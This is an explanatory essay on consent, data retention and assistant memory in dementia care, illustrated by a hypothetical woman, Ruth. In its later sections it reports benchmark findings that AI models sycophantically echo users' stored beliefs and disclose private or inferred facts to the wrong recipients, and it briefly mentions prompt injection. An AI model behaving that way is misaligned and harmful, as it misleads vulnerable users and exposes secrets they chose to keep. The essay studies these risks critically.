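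Advance instructions are difficult to write because people have to imagine both a future illness and a future product. Hedman, Lindqvist and Nygård (2016), in *How older adults with mild cognitive impairment relate to technology*, interviewed six Swedes aged 61 to 86 who had mild cognitive impairment or had recently had it. None would accept camera monitoring at home then, partly because it would make them too aware of their mistakes, but participants commonly considered adopting new technology later if they needed it. Many of Löbe and Petersen's participants with dementia likewise refused the devices for now but could imagine using them as the disease progressed. An instruction that said only "no devices" would leave out their openness to using them later.

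Wishes can also change. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, which Nordgren quotes, says that neither past nor present wishes should automatically take priority. It would weigh how strong the wishes are, how important the decision is and how much distress it is causing. Suppose Ruth wrote that she would welcome sensors everywhere, and now they frighten her. Her fear should probably take priority, because she has to live with them. The decision is harder if she refused sensors in writing and now doesn't notice them. Her indifference is weak evidence of what she wants, so the old refusal should carry more weight.

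Ruth's instructions will last longer if they describe purposes and limits rather than name products. "Nobody may record me in the bathroom" will still make sense after the company replaces its sensors.

### Let's Talk Tech

Supported decision-making means helping people to make their own decisions, for example with plain language, pictures, more time or a trusted companion. *Assistive technologies for people with dementia*, a 2017 paper on ethics, describes a move under the United Nations disability convention from deciding for people to supporting their decisions. This support can keep Ruth in charge for longer than appointing a proxy would. But a helper can steer her, and nobody may notice if the helper is also the person who wants the sensors.

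Berridge, Turner and colleagues built and tested Let's Talk Tech, a web application that a person with mild dementia and a care partner complete together to plan ahead for the use of technology in care (*Advance Planning for Technology Use in Dementia Care*, 2022). Its four modules cover location tracking outside the home, activity sensors inside it, web cameras and artificial companion robots. Each module explains what the technology does and its main risks and benefits, prompts the pair to discuss it, and offers alternatives. The person with dementia then records whether they would want it, and on what conditions. The application produces a summary that the pair can edit later.

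The researchers invited 110 people with mild Alzheimer's disease. Thirty-three enrolled with their care partners, and 29 pairs finished. Each person answered a questionnaire with a researcher available to help, and the pairs then used the application at home without one. An average of four days later, they answered more questions and gave a joint interview.

All 29 pairs completed all four modules, all but two of them in one sitting. Twenty-seven care partners rated the tool helpful or extremely helpful, as did 20 of the 24 people with dementia who answered the question. The other five people with dementia couldn't remember the tool well enough to rate it. About half the pairs found the discussion uncomfortable because it raised worries about decline or being a burden, but all of them said it was worth it. Some participants were still unsure what a companion robot could do, which suggests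 that a one-paragraph explanation of an AI assistant on a consent form may not be enough.

In *"Let's Talk Tech" in the Algorithmic Age*, Berridge and Turner (2024) reported that the preferences recorded by the 29 people with dementia varied a good deal, and that the same person could want one technology and not another. Most wanted each of five controls that the tool offered, including being told about monitoring and being able to pause it. A single "yes to monitoring" box would have captured very few of these preferences.

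The study shows that people with mild Alzheimer's disease can complete such a conversation and have definite preferences at the end. It had no comparison group, and it didn't follow the pairs long enough to find out whether families kept to the recorded choices. All but one of the pairs were couples, 28 of the 29 people with dementia were white, and all of them had already volunteered for research, so the results may not apply to Ruth and a daughter who lives two hours away. Since no researcher was in the room, we can't tell how much care partners influenced the answers.

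Timing was also a problem. Some people thought it was too early to discuss technologies they didn't need. Two care partners said their partners were already past the early stage, and one of these care partners had to rephrase many of the questions. She believed her partner would have answered with better judgement earlier on and thought more about the demands on her. She may have been right, but a care partner could use the same reasoning to dismiss any answer she didn't like.

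### A consent conversation for Ruth

This conversation should have happened before Ruth's sensors were installed, so her daughter has to be willing to remove them. Ruth and her daughter talk at the kitchen table in the late morning, when Ruth is usually at her best, and Ruth has asked her sister to join them. They allow twenty minutes because the researcher in the Let's Talk Tech study noticed that people often tired after thirty to thirty-five.

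Ruth's daughter first explains the worry behind the sensors, that Ruth could fall at night and lie there until someone phoned. She describes the alternatives: a pendant, a call every morning, fewer sensors, or none. She puts a sensor on the table and reads out last Sunday's summary so that Ruth hears what the system infers about her nights. She explains that the company keeps a copy. She also says that if Ruth refuses, she will worry and phone more often, but Ruth won't have to move.

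Then she asks Ruth to explain it back. Ruth says that her daughter gets a letter on Sundays about when Ruth gets up. She doesn't mention the company, so her daughter explains that part again, and Ruth says she doesn't much like it but can put up with it. She agrees to the sensors in the hall and kitchen and on the front door. She wants the ones in the bedroom and bathroom removed, and she doesn't want her conversations summarised. If she becomes unable to decide, she wants her sister to decide for her. Her daughter shows her how to pause the system. They write all this down in Ruth's words, date it, and keep a copy in the kitchen drawer.

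They also agree on when to ask again. The three-month interval is a guess, since none of these studies tested how often people should be asked.

| When | What to ask Ruth | Until she has answered |
|---|---|---|
| After a month's trial | Does she want to keep the system at all? | The trial ends and the sensors stay off |
| Every three months | Does she know the sensors are there, and is she still content with them? | Her last answer stands |
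| An update adds a type of data, an inference or a longer storage period | Does she want that feature? | The feature stays off |
| Someone else wants the summaries | May this person have them, and which parts? | They receive nothing |
| After a hospital stay, a new diagnosis or a marked change in her memory | All of it, with more help if she needs it | Wait for her to recover if she is likely to |
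| She unplugs or covers a sensor, or complains about it | What is bothering her? | It stays off unless she is in serious danger |

Looking for signs of dementia in the data would need a separate conversation. If Ruth one day can't explain the system even with help, her sister will decide, using the paper in the drawer. They will still tell Ruth about the sensors and watch how she reacts.

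## How long recordings last and whether deletion works

Ruth refused to have her conversations summarised, but a refusal only covers future conversations. If the company had switched the feature on a week before anyone asked her, it would have to delete that week's recordings and everything it made from them to undo this. Whether it can depends on retention, meaning how long a company keeps recordings and the data made from them, including copies the user can't see.

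### One recording and its copies

That Wednesday, Ruth told her sister on the phone that she couldn't remember whether she had taken her white tablet. The kitchen speaker recorded twenty seconds of this and sent the audio to the company's servers. The company sent it to an outside vendor, which returned a transcript. From the transcript, the company's software wrote a line for the Sunday email ("Ruth was unsure whether she had taken her medication") and raised its weekly count of memory lapses by one. Overnight, an automatic backup copied all of this. Later, the company added the clip to a collection it uses to train its speech recognition, which has trouble with older voices.

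The product is invented, but its parts are ordinary. Ruth now finds the clip in the app and presses delete.

| Copy | Who holds it | What the delete button does |
|---|---|---|
| Raw recording | The company | Hides it at once and erases it later |
| Transcript and memory count | The company | Removes them only if the company linked them to the recording |
| Line in the Sunday email | Ruth's daughter | Nothing |
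| Backup | The company | Nothing until the backup expires |
| Audio sent for transcription | The vendor | Nothing unless the company passes the request on |
| Training clip | The company | Removes it only if the company can still tell which clip is Ruth's |
| Model trained on the clip | The company | Nothing |

A more careful company could link every item to the original clip, so that deleting the clip also removed the transcript and corrected the count. If it showed summaries in the app instead of emailing them, it could also remove the line from the summary, although Ruth's daughter would still remember it. Companies often remove names from training clips to protect people, but this makes Ruth's clip harder to find when she wants it deleted.

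Deleting only the raw recording can leave Ruth worse off. If she was talking about her sister's tablet and the vendor's software misheard her, deleting the recording erases the only proof of the mistake, while the memory count stays in her file. She would also have to separately delete any fact the assistant saved from the conversation, such as the name of the tablet.

### The stages of deletion

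Small companies often rent storage from large ones, so how quickly they can delete a recording depends partly on the larger company's schedule. Google Cloud (2024) describes four stages for its business customers. After the customer asks for deletion, the system marks the data as deleted, usually within a day. A recovery period of up to 30 days may follow, in case the request was a mistake. The system then treats the space as free and writes over it, which generally takes about two months from the request. Backups last longest, and Google Cloud commits to deleting them within about 180 days of the request. If Ruth pressed delete on 1 March, the last backup of her clip could survive until late August.

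A faster method is to store the data encrypted and delete it by destroying the key. Every copy that depends on that key becomes unreadable at once, including those in backups. But this doesn't affect the email, or the vendor's copy if the vendor uses a different key.

For ordinary personal accounts, Google gives similar figures of about two months for its main systems and up to six for backups. It may keep some data longer, for instance to comply with a legal demand. The delays help protect against accidental deletion, which may be more common among people with failing memories, and against deliberate deletion by a relative who has the password. The problem is that the app labels Ruth's clip "deleted" when the company has only begun to delete it.

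### The Guthrie footage

Nancy Guthrie, 84, disappeared from her home near Tucson, Arizona, on 1 February 2026. She had a Google Nest doorbell camera but no paid subscription to store its video. The county sheriff said at first that the camera had disconnected just before 2 a.m., that its software had detected movement soon afterwards, and that no footage survived. On 10 February the FBI released video of an armed, masked person at her door. FBI director Kash Patel said investigators had recovered it from "residual data located in backend systems" (Riddle and Liedtke, 2026, *Law enforcement thought Nancy Guthrie's smart camera was disconnected*).

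Without a subscription, the newest Nest cameras save up to six hours of activity, and older ones up to three, before it "expires and is deleted", according to Google's *Delete video history and snapshots*. Under that limit, the video should have been deleted by about 8:30 on the morning Guthrie disappeared, but investigators released it nine days later. It clearly lasted longer than the stated period, though outsiders can't tell how long it would have lasted on its own, because investigators may have secured a copy some days before releasing it.

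Google declined to explain the recovery while the investigation continued, so the available explanations are outside experts' guesses. In CBS News' *Cybersecurity experts explain how surveillance footage of Nancy Guthrie's home was recovered*, Alex Stamos described "a very lazy deletion mechanism", in which the system marks a file for deletion but may leave it in place for days, until it needs the space. Another expert suspected that Google keeps a camera's last clip when it sees signs of tampering. He called this speculation but said nothing in the terms of service would prevent it. In Michigan Public's *How the FBI might have gotten inaccessible camera footage* (2026), Jim Jones, who directs a digital forensics programme, said a loss of power can protect existing footage, because the camera stops producing new video to overwrite it.

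According to Android Authority's *Nest Cam footage recovered in kidnap case sparks privacy fears* (2026), the three-hour limit for older cameras applies to the history that users can see, and Google doesn't publish how long raw camera data may stay on its servers. Google's help page states that video history deleted by hand can't be recovered and adds, "We don't keep backups." That is hard to reconcile with Nest's privacy FAQs, which Android Authority found allow for deleted data remaining in backups. Google may mean only that owners can't recover the video themselves.

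The footage came from a doorbell camera, not a care assistant, and was recovered for a criminal investigation. Patel said the authorities had carried out lawful searches, and few people would wish that they had failed. The recovery took them days and required a company's help, so the case doesn't show that a nosy relative could do the same. It does show that a recording may still exist even when the app's video history is empty and a sheriff has said the recording is gone. Despite the video, Guthrie was still missing at the start of November and investigators had named no main suspect, according to CP24's *Authorities rule out new ransom note as not credible* (2026).

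### Alexa and Ring

In May 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely by default. The FTC alleged that when parents asked Amazon to delete the recordings, the company kept written transcripts of what the children had said. The FTC also alleged that Amazon had failed to delete users' location data from all its systems, and that it had improved Alexa using data it should have deleted.

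Amazon denied breaking the law but settled. An order that a federal court approved that July required it to pay $25 million, delete inactive child accounts, and stop using data that customers had asked it to delete when building or improving its products. The charge of keeping recordings too long rested on a children's privacy law, so Ruth couldn't rely on it. The FTC's other charge, that Amazon had broken its promises about deletion, would also apply to a company that misled her.

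On the same day, the FTC accused Ring, Amazon's camera company, of giving employees and contractors far too much access to customers' videos. The agency alleged that one employee had watched thousands of recordings of women over several months, some from cameras in bedrooms and bathrooms, and that Ring had used customers' videos to train software without proper consent. Ring disputed the allegations, said it had dealt with the problems years earlier, and settled for 5.8 million dollars. It had to delete the videos it had improperly reviewed and any models and algorithms derived from them. In 2024 the FTC refunded more than 5.6 million dollars to about 117,000 customers.

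The FTC could therefore require the removal of the trained model as well as the clip, which Ruth's delete button can't do. But that took a federal investigation and came years after employees had watched the videos. A shorter storage period would have left them fewer videos to watch, although it wouldn't have stopped anyone who was looking at the time.

### When a court forbids deletion

Even when a delete button works, a court can order the company to keep the data. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have erased, including ones that users had deleted. OpenAI normally erased deleted conversations within 30 days. *The New York Times* and other publishers were suing OpenAI over copyright and argued that the conversations might contain evidence. The order covered ordinary consumer accounts but not the versions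 for large organisations and universities.

OpenAI objected, and a district judge upheld the order in June. In October the magistrate judge approved an agreement that ended, as of 26 September, the general duty to preserve new conversations. OpenAI resumed its usual deletion schedule, except for some accounts the publishers had flagged. It still had to keep what it had already preserved, under restricted access. So a user who deleted a conversation that summer couldn't be sure it would be gone by the autumn, even though the lawsuit had nothing to do with that user.

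Orders on this scale are unusual, but a dispute with a competitor or a former employee could lead a court to order Ruth's monitoring company to keep her recordings too. To be honest about deletion, the company would need to mention this exception next to the delete button. Software that checks the audio inside the home and then discards it would leave far less for a court to preserve.

### The clinic recordings at Sharp

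*Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025) describes a lawsuit against Sharp, a San Diego health system, that concerns the vendor's copy of patient recordings. Sharp began using Abridge, an AI tool that records appointments and drafts the doctor's notes, in April 2025. According to the complaint, Sharp didn't tell patients, and the audio went to Abridge's servers, where Abridge employees could review it. The plaintiff, Jose Saucedo, says he learned of the recording only when he read the notes from his July appointment. The notes included a statement that he had been told about the recording and had consented, which he denies.

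Saucedo says the clinic apologised when he complained and told him the file could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month. His legal complaint also alleges that Sharp said the vendor couldn't delete it immediately on request, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. If that is accurate, the clinic depended on another company's schedule to delete the recording, as Ruth's company does in the table. The false sentence about consent would be derived data and would remain in his medical record after the audio was deleted.

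These are allegations, including the plaintiff's estimate that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. Sharp declined to comment on the litigation. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, May 2026) listed the case among those for companies to follow and mentioned no ruling in it. The case appears to be still pending.

Patients have since sued other hospitals that use the same tool. In November 2026, *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, 2026) reported a claim that Abridge used recordings from Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio to improve its products. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations. If they are true, the recordings were used for a purpose unrelated to the children's appointments, and deleting the audio after a month wouldn't undo any AI training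 done with it.

Patients may also be unable to obtain a recording while it exists. The American Medical Association's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports that a trial judge in Washington state compared exam-room audio to handwritten notes and ruled that a patient had no right to the audio. The ruling doesn't settle the question for other courts, but if they follow it, a patient who thinks the AI's notes are wrong might have no way to check them before the vendor erases the recording.

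### What American health privacy law leaves out

The US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) applies only to health insurers, the clearinghouses that process their claims, most doctors and hospitals, and the firms that handle patient data for them. It normally doesn't cover a company that sells sensors directly to Ruth's daughter. If Ruth tells her doctor that she forgets her tablets, HIPAA protects the doctor's note but not the same fact in the monitoring company's summary.

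Whether HIPAA applies can depend on who pays. It covers a home health agency that bills Medicare electronically and a monitoring company that handles data on the agency's behalf. It usually doesn't cover an agency that sends someone to cook and clean and takes payment only from the family. HIPAA also stops applying to records once a company has properly removed the details that identify a person, which is one reason the clause in Ruth's consent form about sharing "de-identified" records matters.

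Even where HIPAA applies, it gives patients no general right to have their records deleted and sets no maximum storage period. Patients can ask to see their records and to have mistakes amended. State law may add duties, and the law firm Alston & Bird warns health companies that complying with HIPAA doesn't protect them from claims under state privacy statutes. The Sharp suit relies on California's. Washington state passed a law in 2023 to cover some of the companies that HIPAA misses, and Ruth would have much stronger deletion rights in Seattle than in most American cities. The law covers health information that software infers from other data, requires companies to pass deletion requests on to their vendors, and allows up to six months to delete data from backups.

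### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to nearly any company that handles personal data, whether or not it provides health care. Its storage limitation principle allows a company to keep data in a form that identifies someone only for as long as its purpose requires. The regulation leaves the company to choose the period, but the company has to be able to justify it. It couldn't keep Ruth's phone call just because it might find a use for it.

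Under the GDPR's right to erasure, people can have their data deleted when the company no longer needs it, when it never had a lawful basis for processing it, or when they withdraw their consent and no other legal basis applies. The company normally has a month to respond. It must tell anyone it passed the data to about the deletion, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The right covers transcripts and scores about an identifiable person as well as the recording itself. If Ruth lived in Dublin, she would have a strong claim to the deletion of every copy in the table that the company or its vendor holds, because nobody asked her before switching the feature on. Her daughter's private use of the email would probably fall outside the GDPR, which exempts purely personal and household activities.

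Deleting data from backups and trained models is harder. Britain's law is still largely similar to the EU's, and the British regulator accepts that a company may be unable to erase a backup at once, as long as it doesn't use the data in the meantime and tells the person what will happen to it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in 2024 that whether a trained model still contains personal data must be judged case by case. Ruth therefore can't be sure that a deletion request would cover the model trained on her voice. Companies may also keep data they need for a legal claim or to meet a legal obligation.

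The European rules are clearly better for Ruth than HIPAA, but to use the right to erasure she has to know that a recording exists, remember that she objects to it, and write to the company. Someone with advanced dementia is unlikely to do any of this, so an automatic time limit on recordings protects her better than a delete button.

### What short retention costs

Keeping recordings longer is sometimes better. The Minnesota family whose camera caught an aide handling their mother roughly needed the footage to last until somebody watched it. Suppose Ruth's sister visits every second Sunday and notices a bruise. It could have happened at any time in the previous two weeks. A six-hour limit would have erased nearly all the footage from that period, while a 30-day limit would have kept it. Ruth may not be able to say what happened, so the recording could be the only evidence besides the carer's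 account.

According to Moorman (2026), in *Nancy Guthrie case*, Patel argued in July that delays in bringing in the FBI may have deprived investigators of valuable doorbell footage. He was criticising the local authorities and had a reason to stress the loss, but nobody can recover overwritten data. Leftover data is a poor compromise between privacy and evidence, because Ruth can't be sure it is gone and her family can't be sure it is still there.

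Recordings kept only at home can be stolen. Michelle Dahl, who runs an American group that campaigns against surveillance, told Riddle and Liedtke that people who really need a camera should look for one that doesn't send its footage to the cloud. But the person at Guthrie's door tampered with the camera, and could have taken the footage if the only copy had been inside it. A carer who mistreats Ruth could likewise take a camera's memory card.

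A 30-day limit on all data would also erase medically useful information. If Ruth begins to get up three times a night, her doctor will want to know what was normal for her last year, and nobody could say. This is a good reason to keep some data for years, but it doesn't justify keeping recordings. For each month, the software could store the number of nights it counted, the average number of times she got up, and how much that number typically varied from night to night. That comes to 36 numbers a year, and the company could erase the nightly readings used to calculate them.

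Deleting the raw readings and keeping only monthly averages would still lose useful information. If Ruth's sister stayed for two weeks in March, nobody could later remove the sister's bathroom trips from that month's average. A doctor with a new question couldn't go back to the old readings to answer it. But a future program also couldn't search years of readings for signs of a disease that Ruth never agreed to be tested for, which is the best argument for accepting the loss.

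A sensible arrangement would set different limits for different data. The software could discard ordinary audio as soon as it had checked for a cry for help. Footage of carers at work might last a month or two if the family had a particular worry about them, and the monthly figures could last as long as Ruth wanted. These periods are judgements that depend on how quickly someone would notice a problem in her home. Whoever notices one should be able to lock the relevant recording so that it doesn't expire during an investigation. Ruth's sister and daughter should both have that power, and no single relative should be able to delete a locked recording, because a nephew who managed the account could otherwise erase the evidence against himself.

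## How assistants reuse what they remember

After Ruth deletes a recording of her phone call, the assistant may still have a memory it saved from the call, such as "Ruth sometimes forgets whether she has taken her white tablet." The software can include that sentence in a language model's input the next time Ruth asks for a recipe or her daughter asks how she is.

### From a remark to a saved memory

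CareCall, a chatbot from the South Korean company Naver, telephones people who live alone and asks how they are. *Understanding the Impact of Long-Term Memory on Self-Disclosure* (Jo, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) describes its memory. After each call, a language model writes short sentences about anything notable the person said on five topics: health, meals, sleep, pets and places they visit. The software adds these to its earlier notes and removes any that no longer apply. If someone reports that treatment for leg pain is over, for example, it deletes the note about regular clinic visits. The model itself does not retain information about the person, so during the next call the software gives it the stored notes along with the conversation, which allows it to ask how the leg is.

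Assistants differ in how much of their saved memory they give the model. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *PersistBench* that current assistants increasingly insert the saved memories as text at the start of every conversation. Other systems search the memories and retrieve only the notes that best match the question. If an assistant inserts everything, the model receives a note about Ruth's bladder even when she asks for help with a birthday card. Searching avoids most of that, but it can still retrieve a note that matches the topic of a question and is unsuitable for the person who asked it.

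A recording preserves Ruth's words and tone of voice, so anyone who doubts the transcript can listen again. An assistant's memory is a sentence that software wrote about her, often without noting who else was in the kitchen or why she brought the subject up. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which saved notes sometimes stated a claim more confidently than the user had. For example, "I think the new tablets make me dizzy" might become "Ruth's new tablets make her dizzy." The survey also warns that sensitive notes can pile up indefinitely if nothing makes them expire. Deleting recordings after 30 days therefore does little to limit what the assistant remembers.

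Even an accurate memory can cause trouble when the assistant reuses it. The assistant may bring a fact into a conversation where it doesn't belong, or show it to the wrong person. It may also combine several harmless facts into a sensitive one that Ruth never mentioned.

### A fact in the wrong setting

Ruth asks what commonly causes tiredness. The assistant has saved that she worries about dementia, so its answer is mostly about dementia and barely mentions anaemia or poor sleep. The saved fact has made the answer worse and frightened her, even though nobody else has seen it.

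Pulipaka and colleagues built 500 test cases to study how models use memories. Each case combined a new question with 4 to 16 invented memories. In 200 cases, the memories included facts from other parts of the person's life that the answer didn't need. The researchers gave each question to 18 models three times and counted a failure if an irrelevant memory clearly affected any of the three answers. The median failure rate was 53 per cent, and rates ranged from 4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to 91 per cent for a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.

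Another 200 cases tested for sycophancy, which here means that a model agrees with a user's stored beliefs when it should answer objectively. The median failure rate was over 97 per cent. Suppose the assistant has saved Ruth's belief that her tablets make her dizzy. When she later asks what causes dizziness, it may repeat her own theory to her. Ruth no longer fully trusts her memory, so she could easily mistake this for a second opinion and stop taking the tablets.

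These rates probably overstate how often ordinary users would encounter the problem, because the researchers searched for combinations of questions and memories that made models fail and kept those that also made other models fail. When they swapped memories between cases at random, irrelevant facts affected the answers 2 to 12 times less often.

The differences between models are more useful to a family choosing a product. All 18 models answered the same questions, so the gap between 4 and 91 per cent suggests that an assistant doesn't have to misuse its memory this often. But GPT-5.2 also failed to make full use of relevant memories in 23 of the 100 cases that needed them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 failed in only 2 of those cases, but it used irrelevant memories more often, at 18 per cent. An assistant that rarely mentions Ruth's sore hip at the wrong moment may also fail to consider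 it when she asks for exercises.

### A fact shown to the wrong person

Ruth asks the assistant to write to the council about a missed bin collection. The assistant explains in the letter that she sometimes muddles the days, which she once told it while setting a reminder. In terms of contextual integrity, the assistant has passed the fact to a new recipient for a purpose she didn't intend.

In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested how often models make this kind of mistake. They invented ten people with an average of 147 personal facts each, and asked models to write messages for them to recipients such as landlords, employers and doctors. Each message required some of these facts, but others were inappropriate to share with that recipient. Some of the messages told a landlord about a suspended nursing licence and an emergency room about a withheld bonus.

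Across eight models, the share of facts that leaked ranged from 15 per cent for GPT-4o to 69 per cent for Qwen-3 32B. A fact counts as leaked if the model reveals it even once in five attempts at any task where it doesn't belong. GPT-5 leaked 0.1 per cent of facts after one task, 9.6 per cent after 40 tasks, and 25.1 per cent after five attempts at each of the 40.

This build-up matters for an assistant that Ruth uses every day. If a fact has a probability *p* of being revealed in each use, the chance that it is revealed at least once in *n* uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A 1 per cent chance per message becomes 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, over 100 messages. The formula treats messages as independent, which is only roughly true, but a low rate per message isn't enough to reassure anyone.

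GPT-4o leaked the least partly because it shared the least, including only 44 per cent of the facts its messages needed. Models also tended to choose the right subject but the wrong details. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office about 82 per cent of the financial facts it needed, along with 14 per cent of the financial facts it didn't. A letter from Ruth to a new dentist could go wrong in the same way. The dentist needs to know that she takes blood thinners but not that she has been asking about dementia, though both facts are about her health.

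All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Newer models won't fix the scoring, though, which often leaves out family secrets. GPT-5 judged which facts were appropriate under three different attitudes to privacy, and the researchers scored only the facts on which all three judgements agreed. An assistant couldn't work out from a general rule that the 86-year-old woman in Lee and colleagues' study let her neighbours help her dress but kept this from her son.

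### A clinic visit in three remarks

Over a fortnight, Ruth makes three remarks to her kitchen speaker while she is alone, and the assistant saves a note of each.

| What Ruth says | What the assistant saves | What the note reveals by itself |
|---|---|---|
| "Remind me I've got an appointment on the 14th at ten." | Ruth has an appointment on the 14th at 10 a.m. | When she is busy |
| "The letter about the 14th says to ask for Dr Hale." | Ruth should ask for Dr Hale on the 14th | A doctor's name |
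| "Jean saw Dr Hale when she went to the memory clinic." | Dr Hale works at the memory clinic | Where a doctor works |

Ruth's daughter can also use the assistant from her phone, and she asks it whether her mother is free for lunch on the 14th. The assistant only needs to say that Ruth has an appointment at ten and should be free by one. Instead, it replies that Ruth will be at the memory clinic at ten. Ruth had meant to wait for the results before telling her daughter anything.

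She had no reason to hold back any of the three remarks. Software that checked each note for sensitive content might have flagged the one about the memory clinic, but that note isn't about Ruth. The conclusion could also be false. If Dr Hale treats headaches too, Ruth's daughter is now mistaken about her mother's mind, and Ruth can correct her only by explaining why she is really going.

*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemJoin, a benchmark for measuring this risk. Each of its 288 invented cases spreads a secret over several conversations. The secret links a person to a sensitive service or attribute, a place and a date. The researchers accepted a case only if none of three language models could find the secret in any single conversation and at least two could find it in all the conversations together. Each case ends with an ordinary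 request that doesn't require the secret, such as a message asking to change a payment date.

Six memory systems saved notes from the conversations and retrieved up to five notes for the same small language model, which answered each request three times. The model had instructions not to volunteer private facts that the task didn't need. A case counted as a disclosure if at least two of the three answers stated the whole secret. The model disclosed the secret in 5.9 to 13.9 per cent of cases, depending on the memory system, and in 22.9 per cent when it received the full conversations instead of notes.

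A low disclosure rate does not show that saving notes protects people's secrets. LangMem, the system with the lowest rate, often lost part of the information, and supplied the service, place and date together in only about 60 per cent of attempts. When all three reached the model, the answer stated the secret 13.8 per cent of the time, close to the 14.4 per cent for A-Mem, the system with the highest rate. Notes may even cause disclosures. Of A-Mem's 40 disclosures, 15 came in cases where the model had not disclosed the secret when given the full conversations, though some of these may be due to chance, because a model's answers vary between attempts.

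How much an assistant discloses depends on the links between its notes as well as their contents. In 207 cases, the researchers replaced the names and labels that linked separate notes to the same person, but left the service, place and date visible. Disclosure fell from 16.4 to 7.7 per cent for A-Mem and from 15.0 to 1.9 per cent for another system, MemGPT.

MemJoin is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is, because every test case contains a secret by design, whereas most of what Ruth says to her speaker reveals no secret even when pieced together. The main results come from one open model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The researchers repeated the test on other models with 3 to 31 billion parameters, but not on any of the leading commercial models. With the main model, assistants completed the task in only about a fifth of cases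 even with the best memory system, so they were not very capable. A better model might disclose less, or it might disclose more because it is better at working out the secret. In one model family, the larger version disclosed less than the smaller one, but in another, the largest model generally disclosed more when it reasoned before answering.

### What people tell an assistant with a memory

CareCall is a telephone service in South Korea that aims to help people at risk of dying alone. By October 2022, it was calling around 6,000 people once a week for two or three minutes. Public officials monitor the recordings for warning signs such as skipped meals. CareCall gained its memory in September 2022. Jo and colleagues studied 1,252 calls to 147 people, comparing 66 who used the version with a memory to 81 who used the version without one.

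When the chatbot had the memory, people gave details about their health at a rate of about 59 per 100 calls, against 27 without it. They also thanked the chatbot more. One man at first called it an answering machine. After it asked about his back pain, he began to share more, and in a later call he mentioned that he was taking psychiatric medication. An 81-year-old woman asked, "Even your family can't remember everything, can they?" and said she always looked forward to the calls.

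Officials can use such details to notice that someone needs help, but the assistant can also misuse them later. Two of the nine people the researchers interviewed disliked the assistant's memory. A 65-year-old man who took blood pressure medicine found the follow-up questions too personal and avoided them by saying "I'm doing alright". A 61-year-old man didn't want a chatbot to remind him that he had been ill.

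The memory probably caused some of the increase, since people often gave details in reply to questions the chatbot could ask only because of its notes. But the comparison is biased in favour of the memory group. The researchers left out 27 people from that group because the chatbot never used a saved fact in their calls, and people who say little give it little to save. They had no way to leave out similar people from the other group. The calls with the memory also took place later in the year, some after the launch of ChatGPT had made chatbots more familiar.

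Yang (2025), in *The Impact of Memorization Capability on User's Privacy Disclosure Behavior*, found the opposite in a quasi-experiment with 84 people: memory made them less willing to share private data with a health chatbot, mainly because they saw greater risks. Both results could be right, because Yang measured willingness, while Jo and colleagues counted what isolated people said to a caller that asked about their health. People can be wary of a feature and still answer a friendly question. If so, Ruth's openness with her assistant would be poor evidence that she is comfortable with what it stores.

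### Feared and confirmed exposure

Evidence confirms an exposure when it shows that a real person's saved memory reached someone who shouldn't have had it. The benchmark results don't meet this standard because the people in the messages were invented, even though the models did write the messages. Warnings about new memory features don't meet it either, though they may still be justified.

ChatGPT's Computer History, which turns what someone does across apps and websites on a Mac into memories and a timeline that ChatGPT can use, has drawn such warnings. It records clicks, typing and switches between apps, according to 9to5Mac, and replaces an earlier experiment that relied on screenshots. Users have to switch it on, and they can exclude particular apps, pause it or delete the history. *OpenAI's ChatGPT Computer History Feature Raises Privacy and Security Concerns*, an entry in the OECD's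 AI incident monitor, lists the main fears as a data breach and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to make a model follow them. The entry classifies the feature as a hazard and reports no actual harm.

IT Brief Australia reports that Computer History keeps its record of events for up to 48 hours, but the memories it makes from them stay on the computer as plain text until the user deletes them. The feature isn't an eldercare product, but a relative who helps Ruth with her computer could switch it on for her.

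A lack of reports is also weaker evidence that no harm occurred when an assistant reuses a memory than when someone steals a password. Ruth's daughter would probably see the answer about the 14th as helpful, and Ruth might never learn of it, so neither would report an incident.

### Keeping memories away from the model

The cheapest remedy is to tell the model to be discreet. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that such instructions reduced leaks mainly by making GPT-5 share less of everything, including what the recipient needed. Yang and colleagues tried this and four other remedies on MemJoin. These are the results for A-Mem:

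| Remedy | Cases with a disclosure | Cases with the task completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 20.1% |
| Stronger privacy instructions | 13.2% | 20.2% |
| Masking personal details in the notes | 0% | 5.2% |
| Removing names and labels that link notes | 5.6% | 19.2% |
| Retrieving only one note | 0% | 13.2% |
| Having a second model filter the answer | 0% | 27.8% |

The filter looks best, but it had information about what each task permitted, which a home assistant might not have. Most of its gain in completed tasks came from tasks that required leaving out personal information. Retrieving less can also cause failures. When Pulipaka and colleagues made the search for matching memories strict enough to stop irrelevant facts from affecting answers, the models failed in 97 per cent of the cases that needed a memory.

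Another approach is to keep memories in separate areas. *PersistBench* and similar work mostly give the model one flat list of memories and rely on it to judge which are relevant, as *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) says of earlier research. A company could block the assistant from reading Ruth's health notes when it writes to the council. This would have prevented the remark about muddled days only if the software had filed that memory under health. It wouldn't help with the dentist, who needs some health notes but not others.

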